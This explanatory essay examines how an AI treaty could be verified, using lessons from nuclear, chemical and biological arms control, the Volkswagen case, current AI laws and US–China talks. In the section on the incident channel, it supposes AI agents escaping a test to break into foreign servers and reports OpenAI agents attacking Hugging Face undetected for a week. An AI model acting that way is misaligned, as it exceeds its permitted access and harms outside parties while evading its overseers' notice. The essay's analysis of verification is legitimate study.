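The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. Those members sign comprehensive safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, the operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what is in the facility.

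The IAEA uses "significant quantities" to decide how much missing nuclear material matters. A significant quantity is its estimate of the amount needed for one nuclear weapon, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. According to Baker, critics think a weapon could need only one-eighth to one-half as much.

Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect a loss of nuclear material. Inspectors try to visit often enough to catch a diversion before the state could finish a weapon, so the time between visits depends on the material.

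Nuclear inspectors measure many containers quickly and roughly to detect a lot of material missing from a few, and measure a random sample precisely to detect a little missing from many. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. Inspectors at an AI data centre could similarly count every rack, then open a few servers at random to check serial numbers and look for tampering.

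For AI, a significant quantity might be the computing needed to train one dangerous model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which works roughly this way. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing a model needs, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb is fairly stable. If efficiency triples every year, the effect is like the plutonium needed for a bomb falling from 8 kg to under 1 kg in two years.

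Timeliness would be harder for AI. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 H100 chips take 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, about the same as the shortest interval between nuclear inspections. A cluster of 100,000 takes three days. Visiting inspectors would usually arrive after the run had finished, so the verifier would need equipment that stays in the building.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites while it tried to develop nuclear weapons. According to DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, major parts of the programme were far from any declared site and had no obvious connection to one. Other undeclared work took place at the declared sites.

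Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. Analysts found microscopic particles of uranium on the clothing of hostages Iraq had held, which first revealed that the country had been enriching uranium. The Acronym Institute writes that Iraq might otherwise have produced a weapon in late 1993.

The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had little means of checking whether they were complete. Experts cited by Baker give several reasons why negotiators had accepted this gap. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities, and they thought most states would find it too difficult to build every stage of fuel production alone. They also believed that governments would refuse to give inspectors wide access. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would also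 depend on intelligence agencies to find and report secret ones, an approach that failed in Iraq.

*Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes the five-year review that followed. PNNL, an American national laboratory, notes that the IAEA could make some of the resulting changes under its existing agreements, but others required a new legal instrument. Each state has to accept that instrument, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, separately.

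A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including its uranium mines and its trade in equipment for enriching uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Inspectors can request access to almost any location, often with 24 hours' notice. The state must also issue them long-term visas within a month, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, which makes it harder to delay a visit through paperwork. At a site the state did not have to declare, however, inspectors may at first take only environmental samples. A state that says it cannot provide access must try to satisfy inspectors another way, such as by showing them an adjacent location.

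Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory then checks for traces of nuclear material. This method is valuable because it can reveal past work in a building that nobody was monitoring. AI has no good equivalent. If a chip has trained a forbidden model, it carries no known trace of that work once someone has wiped its memory. Network taps and counters inside chips could provide a record, but only if someone had installed them before the training run.

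Lawyers have disagreed about whether the IAEA could search for undeclared material in a state without an Additional Protocol. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) disagrees with Laura Rockwood, formerly the agency's head safeguards lawyer, on this point. If an AI treaty left its inspectors' authority equally unclear, the host state could dispute that authority when they asked to see an undeclared site.

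### How well the stronger safeguards have worked

The Additional Protocol has had few serious tests. Iran is the only state known to have violated its obligations in a way that suggested a weapons programme while it was applying the protocol. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites there and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Baker reports that tips from other states had led inspectors to at least some of these sites, and that such tips appear irreplaceable in the search for hidden facilities.

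It can take years to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports that in 2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. If an AI verifier took this long to check that a developer had declared everything, its reports would cover models that were already out of date.

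Inspectors can also lose their access. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). The agency stopped all verification work there in June 2025, when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities. A year later, it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to Azatutyun's *ԱԷՄԳ-ն չի կարողանում ստուգել Իրանի ուրանի պաշարների հետ կապված իրավիճակը*. The last estimate was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

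On 24 June 2026, the IAEA's director general said he expected inspections in Iran to resume soon (Jairoudieh 2026, *IAEA chief says inspections in Iran expected to resume soon*). If an AI verifier lost access for a year, a site with 10,000 chips could complete about a dozen training runs of 10²⁵ operations each.

Inspectors in North Korea detected a false declaration, but the inspection regime did not prevent the country from acquiring nuclear weapons. Their first visits, in 1992, showed that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared. It refused a special inspection, threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later announced its withdrawal, several years before it acquired nuclear weapons. Better detection would not have changed the outcome, because other states already knew the declaration was false.

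### Chemical weapons and the unused challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for routine inspections, challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use of chemical weapons. In routine inspections, staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check what states have declared. By June 2014 they had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as "cooperative events".

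A challenge inspection is for suspected cheating. Any member can ask the OPCW for one against another member, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The inspectors can go to an undeclared site, and the host state cannot refuse the visit.

The convention's verification annex lets the host limit what inspectors see, under rules known as managed access. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and open only a random selection of rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. These limits work when inspectors are looking for a nerve agent, which they can detect without reading files. If an AI treaty copied the rules directly, a host could conceal a violation by logging off its computers.

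The timing would also have to change. The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Removing every trace of a banned chemical from a plant in those five days would be difficult, but a developer could copy a model's weights to another site and erase the originals in far less time. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the chemical site while they wait, but this would not detect weights sent over a network.

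No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, although the OPCW recorded a trial inspection in the United States in 2001. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers requesting one after an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 that killed about 43 people. Syria had joined the convention in 2013, but the OPCW relied on ad hoc investigations there, separate from the convention's own procedure for alleged use. In 2020 one of these investigations found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons in several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

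One explanation for the lack of challenge inspections is that governments had less confrontational options. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that the OPCW has successfully handled various shortcomings with measures such as informal clarification and technical help. A formal challenge is also risky for the state that makes it. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and it may have exposed an intelligence source. The accused state can also respond with its own challenge.

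The right to request a challenge inspection might still deter cheating, since a state considering a secret plant cannot be sure that nobody will request one. But it evidently did not deter Syria, and nobody knows how well a real challenge inspection would work.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no verification system. Harack and colleagues give two reasons. First, the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Second, because defensive and offensive research look alike, inspectors would have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology, potentially including trade secrets.

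The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in ostensibly civilian laboratories run by an organisation called Biopreparat, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

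This history weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers in verification. Most people on the programme probably knew only part of the work, and a police state gave them all the same reason to stay silent. A calculation that ignores these conditions greatly overstates the risk of exposure. If 30,000 people worked on the programme and each had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of keeping it secret for even one year would have been about one in ten trillion.

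From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not detect cheating and would put defence and business secrets at risk. Supporters thought some transparency would be better than none. A weak inspection can create false confidence, as in Iraq, but without inspectors the members had no agreed way to investigate an event like the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

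### Counting missiles and measuring warheads

The first American–Soviet agreements to limit nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would be spies. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed inspections. Each side told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors went to count and measure them. They visited only declared sites, while satellites and spies looked for undeclared ones.

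The treaties gave each side a fixed number of inspections a year, so either could use one without accusing the other of a violation. This may help explain why the two governments inspected each other routinely, whereas no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention would request a challenge inspection. A quota of short-notice visits to data centres could have the same advantage.

Inspectors often needed to see very little. Under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited long-range weapons, the host opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips without seeing what was in their memory, though the host would have no such cover for a model's weights.

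The United States and the Soviet Union needed long, detailed rules to make inspections acceptable. Harack and colleagues note that the verification protocol for START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, ran to 500 pages.

In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile, and later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. The United States could observe the missile's test flights from a distance, but a training run in a hidden data centre produces no comparable signal.

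Researchers have also tried to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without revealing the warhead's design. The warhead's radiation would confirm this, but a full measurement could also reveal the design. Researchers therefore proposed putting an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. A simple computer in the barrier compares the measurement with an agreed threshold, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, then shows a green or red light and deletes the measurement.

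The inspector may still worry that the host has rigged the device to show a green light, and the host that the device keeps a secret copy of the data. One answer is to build several identical devices together, choose one at random for the measurement and take others apart. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on prototypes between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. No arms control treaty has yet used such a device to confirm a warhead.

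The enclaves and sealed computers that researchers propose for confidential AI evaluation are similar in purpose to the warhead device. However, the warhead device only has to make a simple check of a physical quantity. A device that gave a yes-or-no result on whether a model is dangerous would have to run a whole evaluation, and the result would be only as good as the test.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

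Volkswagen deceived its regulators without any government's help. Its software recognised the official test and changed how the emission controls worked. The regulators assumed that a car would behave on the road roughly as it did in the laboratory, and they did not notice the deception for more than five years.

The evidence that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating came from outside the official testing system. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One of the two Volkswagens emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the American limit, and the other at 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which suggested that the equipment was working and that the limit was achievable on the road. The researchers were not looking for cheating, and the non-profit that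 funded the study had hoped to show how clean American diesels were.

Volkswagen then took more than a year to admit to the software. It first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve them. Regulators repeated the tests and refused to approve the next year's models without a better explanation. Volkswagen made the admission in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide turned out to have the software.

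Testing a public AI product through ordinary accounts is the closest equivalent of the road test. But the researchers in West Virginia had the whole car and measured its exhaust themselves, whereas requests to most AI products go to the developer's servers. Testing through public accounts also misses models that the developer never releases, just as a road test misses vehicles that are never sold. The regulators' power to withhold approval was at least as important as the measurements, because Volkswagen had been able to explain those away.

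### Whether the nuclear comparison holds for AI

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those states have already managed in nuclear arms control. For example, the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which was probably at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. In his view, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and states would have to set up a limited inspection system early and be able to expand it later.

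The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, extended its inspections to all declared facilities in a state, and started searching for secret ones only after it had failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. In the 1990s it adopted some new techniques quickly because member governments could approve them by majority vote. Changes that each country had to ratify took years longer. These delays are a reason to give an AI inspectorate some flexibility from the start, since AI changes much faster than nuclear technology.

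Visits need not be prohibitively expensive. The IAEA's nearly 3,000 field checks in 2025 covered more than 1,400 sites, or about two checks per site. If its budget is still around $150 million, it spends about $50,000 per check. An agency that inspected 1,000 data centres at the same rate and cost would need about $107 million a year, less than 4% of the price of the chips in one data centre with 100,000 H100s. This estimate excludes any monitoring equipment, and Harack and colleagues warn that inspectors could not physically check millions of chips at frequent intervals. They recommend that inspectors approve a data centre at the start, check later changes and make random or challenge visits.

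Harack and colleagues also expect human inspectors to be less threatening in a data centre than at a missile base, because walking past racks of servers reveals little about what they are computing. The supply chain is another advantage, since very few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, whereas a state can mine or import uranium from many places.

Other researchers think the comparison is misleading. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting that a system could cause harm, and techniques for examining a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans dangerous abilities, since two countries could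 disagree about whether a model had them. It is weaker against a limit on computing, because inspectors can count chips.

Harack and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, which they say concluded that verification of AI would be politically infeasible. They reply that this conclusion overlooks new methods of checking computations without revealing their contents, but these methods depend on equipment that is still mostly being designed or piloted. They also acknowledge that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never accepted significant restraint on a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. States gave up chemical and biological weapons when the most powerful of them already had nuclear weapons.

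States may also be unwilling to bear the burden of verification. In 2023, Baker thought they would accept a smaller burden for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a fairly low priority, though he expected this might change. There are signs that it has. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries might verify together, but cautions that the available methods vary in maturity.

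Most frontier developers are private companies, which is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Chemical weapons inspectors already visit thousands of industrial sites, and governments have passed laws to make companies cooperate. The Australian Government (1994), for example, made it an offence to interfere with the inspectors' monitoring equipment or give them false documents. Countries without nuclear weapons once feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering their civilian plants for inspection. Japan also pushed for especially strict confidentiality rules, and the IAEA has reported that it had no substantiated leaks. But concern about pharmaceutical secrets helped defeat the biological weapons protocol, and AI companies may have even more to lose if a rival learns their methods.

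A more fundamental difference is that model weights can be copied. A careful inspector can notice that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. Nuclear accounting can therefore guide the tracking of chips but not of models. An inspector's findings about a model also go out of date sooner than findings about a reactor.

AI development at its present scale resembles the nuclear case more than the biological one because it needs scarce equipment, large buildings and a lot of electricity. This could change as algorithms improve. If a hundred chips in a shipping container were enough to train a dangerous model, or to adapt a stolen one, a verifier would face much the same problem as the negotiators of the biological protocol faced. The equipment would be common, the forbidden work would look like permitted work, and inspectors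 would have to examine the secrets of many honest companies to find one that was cheating.

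## Laws and official positions: what is allowed now and what would have to be added

Several governments have given their own officials a legal right to examine AI developers' secrets, and the European Union can use its powers against foreign companies that sell in Europe. But the main AI laws do not let officials from a rival state into a developer's offices or data centres, and other laws would keep them out.

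### What governments can demand now

The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that recent measures in the European Union, the United States and China provide for audits by oversight bodies, but also require developers to document and report on their own systems. The board cautions that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Penalties give companies a reason to report honestly, but officials still need a way to detect false reports.

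Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose AI model. If these are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across Europe, it can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts to do this, and it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026.

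Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. If the Commission had a 30% chance of catching a false answer, the expected fine would be at most €180 million, which a company might accept to protect a product worth billions. An adversarial developer could also exploit gaps in the Act. Its rules on evaluating general-purpose models give no express right to enter a data centre. They apply to models on the European market, so a model a company keeps for its own use may fall outside them. Purely military and national security systems are exempt.

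California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that amount about every 26 minutes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The paper adds that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

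SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so an outsider will have to check what a company reports. How much an audit uncovers will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can demand to see.

Britain's AISI has no statutory mandate. It tests models with the developer's permission and cannot fine a company that refuses. The American centre, CAISI, also works through voluntary agreements. The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force, so a company that broke its promise to admit an auditor would face no penalty under it.

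China's 2023 rules on generative AI give officials more direct powers. A company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Officials can inspect the service, and the company must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Much of the testing concerns what a model says, including about politics. The rules do not cover models that a company never offers to the public.

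| Law or scheme | Entry to premises | Power to compel | Publication | Foreign evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express right for general-purpose models | Information and access to the model | Within confidentiality rules | Only experts the Commission appoints |
| California's SB 53 | None | Companies must disclose and report | Yearly state summary without company names | No role |
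| British AISI | By invitation | None | Subject to its agreements with developers | It tests American models by consent |
| American CAISI | By invitation | None | Subject to its agreements with developers | Joint work with allied institutes |
| China's 2023 rules | Officials may inspect | Explanations and technical help | Lists of registered services | No role |

The EU is the closest thing to a foreign evaluator with legal force, because an American or Chinese company that wants European customers has to accept its rules. It has this power only over companies that want to sell in Europe, so a state laboratory with no customers could ignore the Commission.

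### Laws that would keep foreign inspectors out

In June 2026, an American order cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Without exemptions, such an order would exclude any inspectors China might send, as well as staff of the British and Singaporean institutes. An American evaluation firm would also have to keep its foreign employees off the work. The United States would have to exempt inspectors from such orders before it could promise anyone an inspection.

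Older export rules cause a similar problem. Scher and colleagues point out that an American organisation needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign person, because American law treats the sharing as an export. This can apply even to a conversation in an office in California. Scher and colleagues cite the rule as a way to contain dangerous research within a country, but without an exemption it would also restrict what an engineer could tell foreign inspectors checking that the research had stopped.

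China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The government could also classify details of a data centre as state secrets, which might make it a crime for an engineer to answer an inspector's questions about them. As with the American rules, the government could grant exemptions, but it could also withdraw them if an inspection became awkward.

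The American law that punishes federal employees for disclosing a company's trade secrets would not cover an inspector who works for the Chinese government or an international body. A treaty would need to create its own duty of confidentiality, with penalties that each inspector's government or agency agreed to impose.

The American constitution also limits searches of private property. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the government to obtain a warrant if the owner of a site refused an inspection. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine visit, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, which the government can get only with probable cause. Congress later let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

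If an AI treaty followed this model, an American judge would have to accept China's grounds for suspecting an American data centre. The evidence might come from a spy or an intercepted message that China would not want to reveal. Congress could avoid some of this difficulty by making consent to inspection a condition of a licence to operate a large AI cluster. Close supervision has a domestic precedent. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. These inspectors are American officials, so the law would have to extend the same access to foreigners.

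### Declarations and rights of entry in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most complete model of such an agreement in November 2025. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They also acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing some benefits of AI, giving up America's lead and risking leaks of sensitive information.

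The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later add members. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would track chips, monitor their use and advise on the rules. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change a training limit or the definition of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The emergency power would avoid the delays that occurred in reforming the nuclear regime.

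Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. It would also have to register the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

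The 120-day deadline for the register is a weak point. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 undeclared H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations before the register was due, enough for 40 training runs at the treaty's upper limit. Scher and colleagues consider having clusters declared in stages, with those above 100,000 chips due in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would bring the most dangerous sites under inspection sooner, but they warn that it might give states more time to hide the smaller ones.

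Under the treaty, a company with 5,000 H100s would need approval for any training run that used the whole cluster for more than about 83 minutes, and could not train a model that way for more than six days. Before an approved run, its government would have to report the training code and data and estimate how much computing the run would use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The company could use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training or order a pause.

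This gives each power a veto over the other's medium-sized training runs. The evidence would be much stronger than a company's own report, because rival inspectors would see the code before the run and could watch it happen. Either government could also delay a harmless medical model for unrelated reasons. The technical body could exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but any council member could veto the exemption.

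The draft provides for continuous monitoring of declared data centres. Possible methods include inspectors, cameras, sensors and repeated calculations. It also suggests placing sites within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. This would stop a state from delaying inspectors by putting its chips somewhere remote, but it would not by itself give them a right to enter on 12 hours' notice.

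Inspecting undeclared sites requires challenge inspections, which the Executive Council would approve. The draft requires consensus for the council's proactive decisions. If that rule applied to challenge inspections, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. A regime between adversaries needs the same default in favor of inspection, or a fixed annual quota like the one in the missile treaties.

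### Protecting secrets, inspectors and witnesses

Under the draft, inspectors would have supervised access to training code and data, with a log of what they opened, and could not take storage devices or data away. This form of managed access protects files better than ideas, because an inspector could still remember a training method that fits on one page.

The treaty's own limits would reduce this risk. If companies may train only with techniques from an approved list, their code should contain few new methods worth stealing. A milder agreement that only required safety tests and let developers keep improving their models would expose more valuable secrets. Stricter limits on development can therefore make inspection easier to accept.

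Scher and colleagues suggest that sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, could have more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. They expect this to make the agreement more acceptable, since many such sites do no forbidden work. But a government that wanted to cheat would have a strong reason to classify its secret training project as sensitive. The automatic monitoring would therefore have to be at least as reliable as a human visit, and most of the necessary equipment is still being designed or piloted.

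Inspectors also need protection from the host country. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats them much like diplomats, so the host cannot arrest them or seize their papers, samples or equipment. Without this, a government could hold an inspector on a spying charge just before an unwelcome report. But immunity would also make it harder to punish an inspector who stole a company's methods. The convention lets the head of the inspectorate waive an inspector's immunity. An AI treaty could copy this and, ideally, also provide compensation for the company.

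A treaty binds states, so each state needs its own laws to bind companies. Scher and colleagues propose that every member create or empower an agency to tell researchers what the treaty restricts and to punish violations. They cite as a precedent the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, almost 18 months after the convention took effect. An AI treaty with a 120-day deadline would need national laws ready before it took effect, or companies could lawfully refuse to cooperate.

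Existing whistleblower laws were not written to cover reports to international inspectors. California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. It does not protect an engineer who reports to a foreign inspector, and the engineer might also be breaking export or secrecy laws. A treaty would have to list the inspectorate as a lawful recipient of such reports and require each member to suspend conflicting laws for them.

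The draft allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers who have worked on restricted subjects. The researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which could protect the researcher from threats or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. But this oversight would also put an official in the room who could later punish the researcher for answering honestly. Scher and colleagues separately suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and money.

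### Refusals, disputes and violations

A verification-based agreement needs an adverse inference, the presumption that a party refusing access has something to hide. Several rules in the draft treaty work this way. The technical body can reject a training run if its staff do not get enough access to the data. If it cannot tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the chips must be switched off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Any unauthorised development above the treaty's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove intent.

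Under these rules, the party that controls the evidence bears the consequences of uncertainty. A rival could abuse them to shut down useful data centres by repeatedly claiming that it lacked assurance. The draft guards against this by giving each member of the Executive Council a veto over the technical body's decisions. But the United States or China could also use its veto to cancel a justified order to switch off its own chips. The rules would therefore bind the two countries most likely to build dangerous models less tightly than every other country.

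The same difficulty affects disputes. Members would commit to a process for resolving them, but a council of two that needs consensus has no way to break a tie. Scher and colleagues respond to this imbalance of power by supporting independent checks, in which America and China would each gather intelligence and decide for themselves whether the other was complying. This suits two states that would not accept a court's judgement on their security, but it does little to settle other members' disputes.

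Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could use other means to disrupt or impede the forbidden development. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips in declared places makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable, which should deter cheating. A state might worry that a rival could use the declared locations as a list of targets. To accept this, it would have to believe that a secret AI project was more dangerous than disclosing where its data centres were.

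A narrower agreement would need a less drastic response. If it required only safety tests before release, a developer that refused inspectors could lose permission to sell the model in the other members' markets. The EU's fines and market rules could support this penalty without a threat of force. But they would do little against a secret military model, because it would not be for sale.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

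The US and Chinese governments began discussing AI well before they had agreed on anything to inspect. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the leaders' summit in May 2026, while the US at first did not issue a matching statement. According to the article, worry about intent, access, verification, security and relative advantage is likely to make the talks fragile. Officials from both countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which describes the exchanges as candid and constructive.

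Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed on a "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out US aims for the AI dialogue with China in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes from his prepared remarks. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. His stated aims did not include inspections of each other's developers.

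Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent afterwards told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Accounts of the summit do not establish whether officials also held the separate exchange due by November, or whether it produced anything on testing. The leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

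A verifier could check little under the understanding on military AI until the two sides agreed on which actions are major, what counts as human involvement and what records would prove it. For example, an officer who approved every recommendation within two seconds would technically be involved. In an interview with VOA, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly called for clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands.

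The incident channel is more practical. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, for example if AI agents escaped from an American test and broke into Chinese servers. But it works only if the reporting government knows what happened and chooses to disclose it. In July, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the American government could not have warned China promptly and accurately based on OpenAI's reports.

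The channel could still produce some evidence about honesty. Each government would sometimes learn of the other's incidents from its own intelligence and could check whether a warning had arrived. If China knew of ten serious American incidents and had received warnings about nine, it would have more reason to trust the channel than if it had received warnings about two. But the record would be better evidence of how a government handles incidents than of whether its declarations are complete, because a government might report embarrassing accidents promptly to earn trust while hiding a forbidden project.

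### Chinese views and the joint paper of November 2026

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, as cited by Rediff. His statement is compatible with inspections but does not commit China to accepting any.

Some Chinese researchers have been more specific. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for rigorous evaluation of dangerous abilities before release and says that oversight can continue afterwards. Developers could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, then use cryptography to prove some facts to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or data. Dong mainly argues that nobody should have to accept records that only the developer holds. This is very close to the reasoning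 behind a verification-based regime, although an outsider could check such a proof without entering a Chinese data centre.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting at Fudan University where researchers from the U.S.-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars discussed each country's rules for frontier AI. Such meetings cannot grant access, but negotiators would need the groundwork, because an inspection clause fails if one side does not know which of the other's laws forbids it.

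On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Shih and colleagues on how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. Its 12 authors include Chinese and Western researchers. For example, "this cluster trained no model above 10²⁴ operations in March" can be checked, unlike "AI should remain under human control".

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Of the methods covered earlier, audits and interviews are oversight-based, zero-knowledge proofs are proof-based, and network taps and power meters are infrastructure-based. Combining the approaches makes sense because each fails in different circumstances.

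The paper says that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry. The researchers who wrote it do not speak for their governments. Its main political value is that researchers from both countries put their names to the same list of methods, which gives officials a starting point that neither side imposed on the other.

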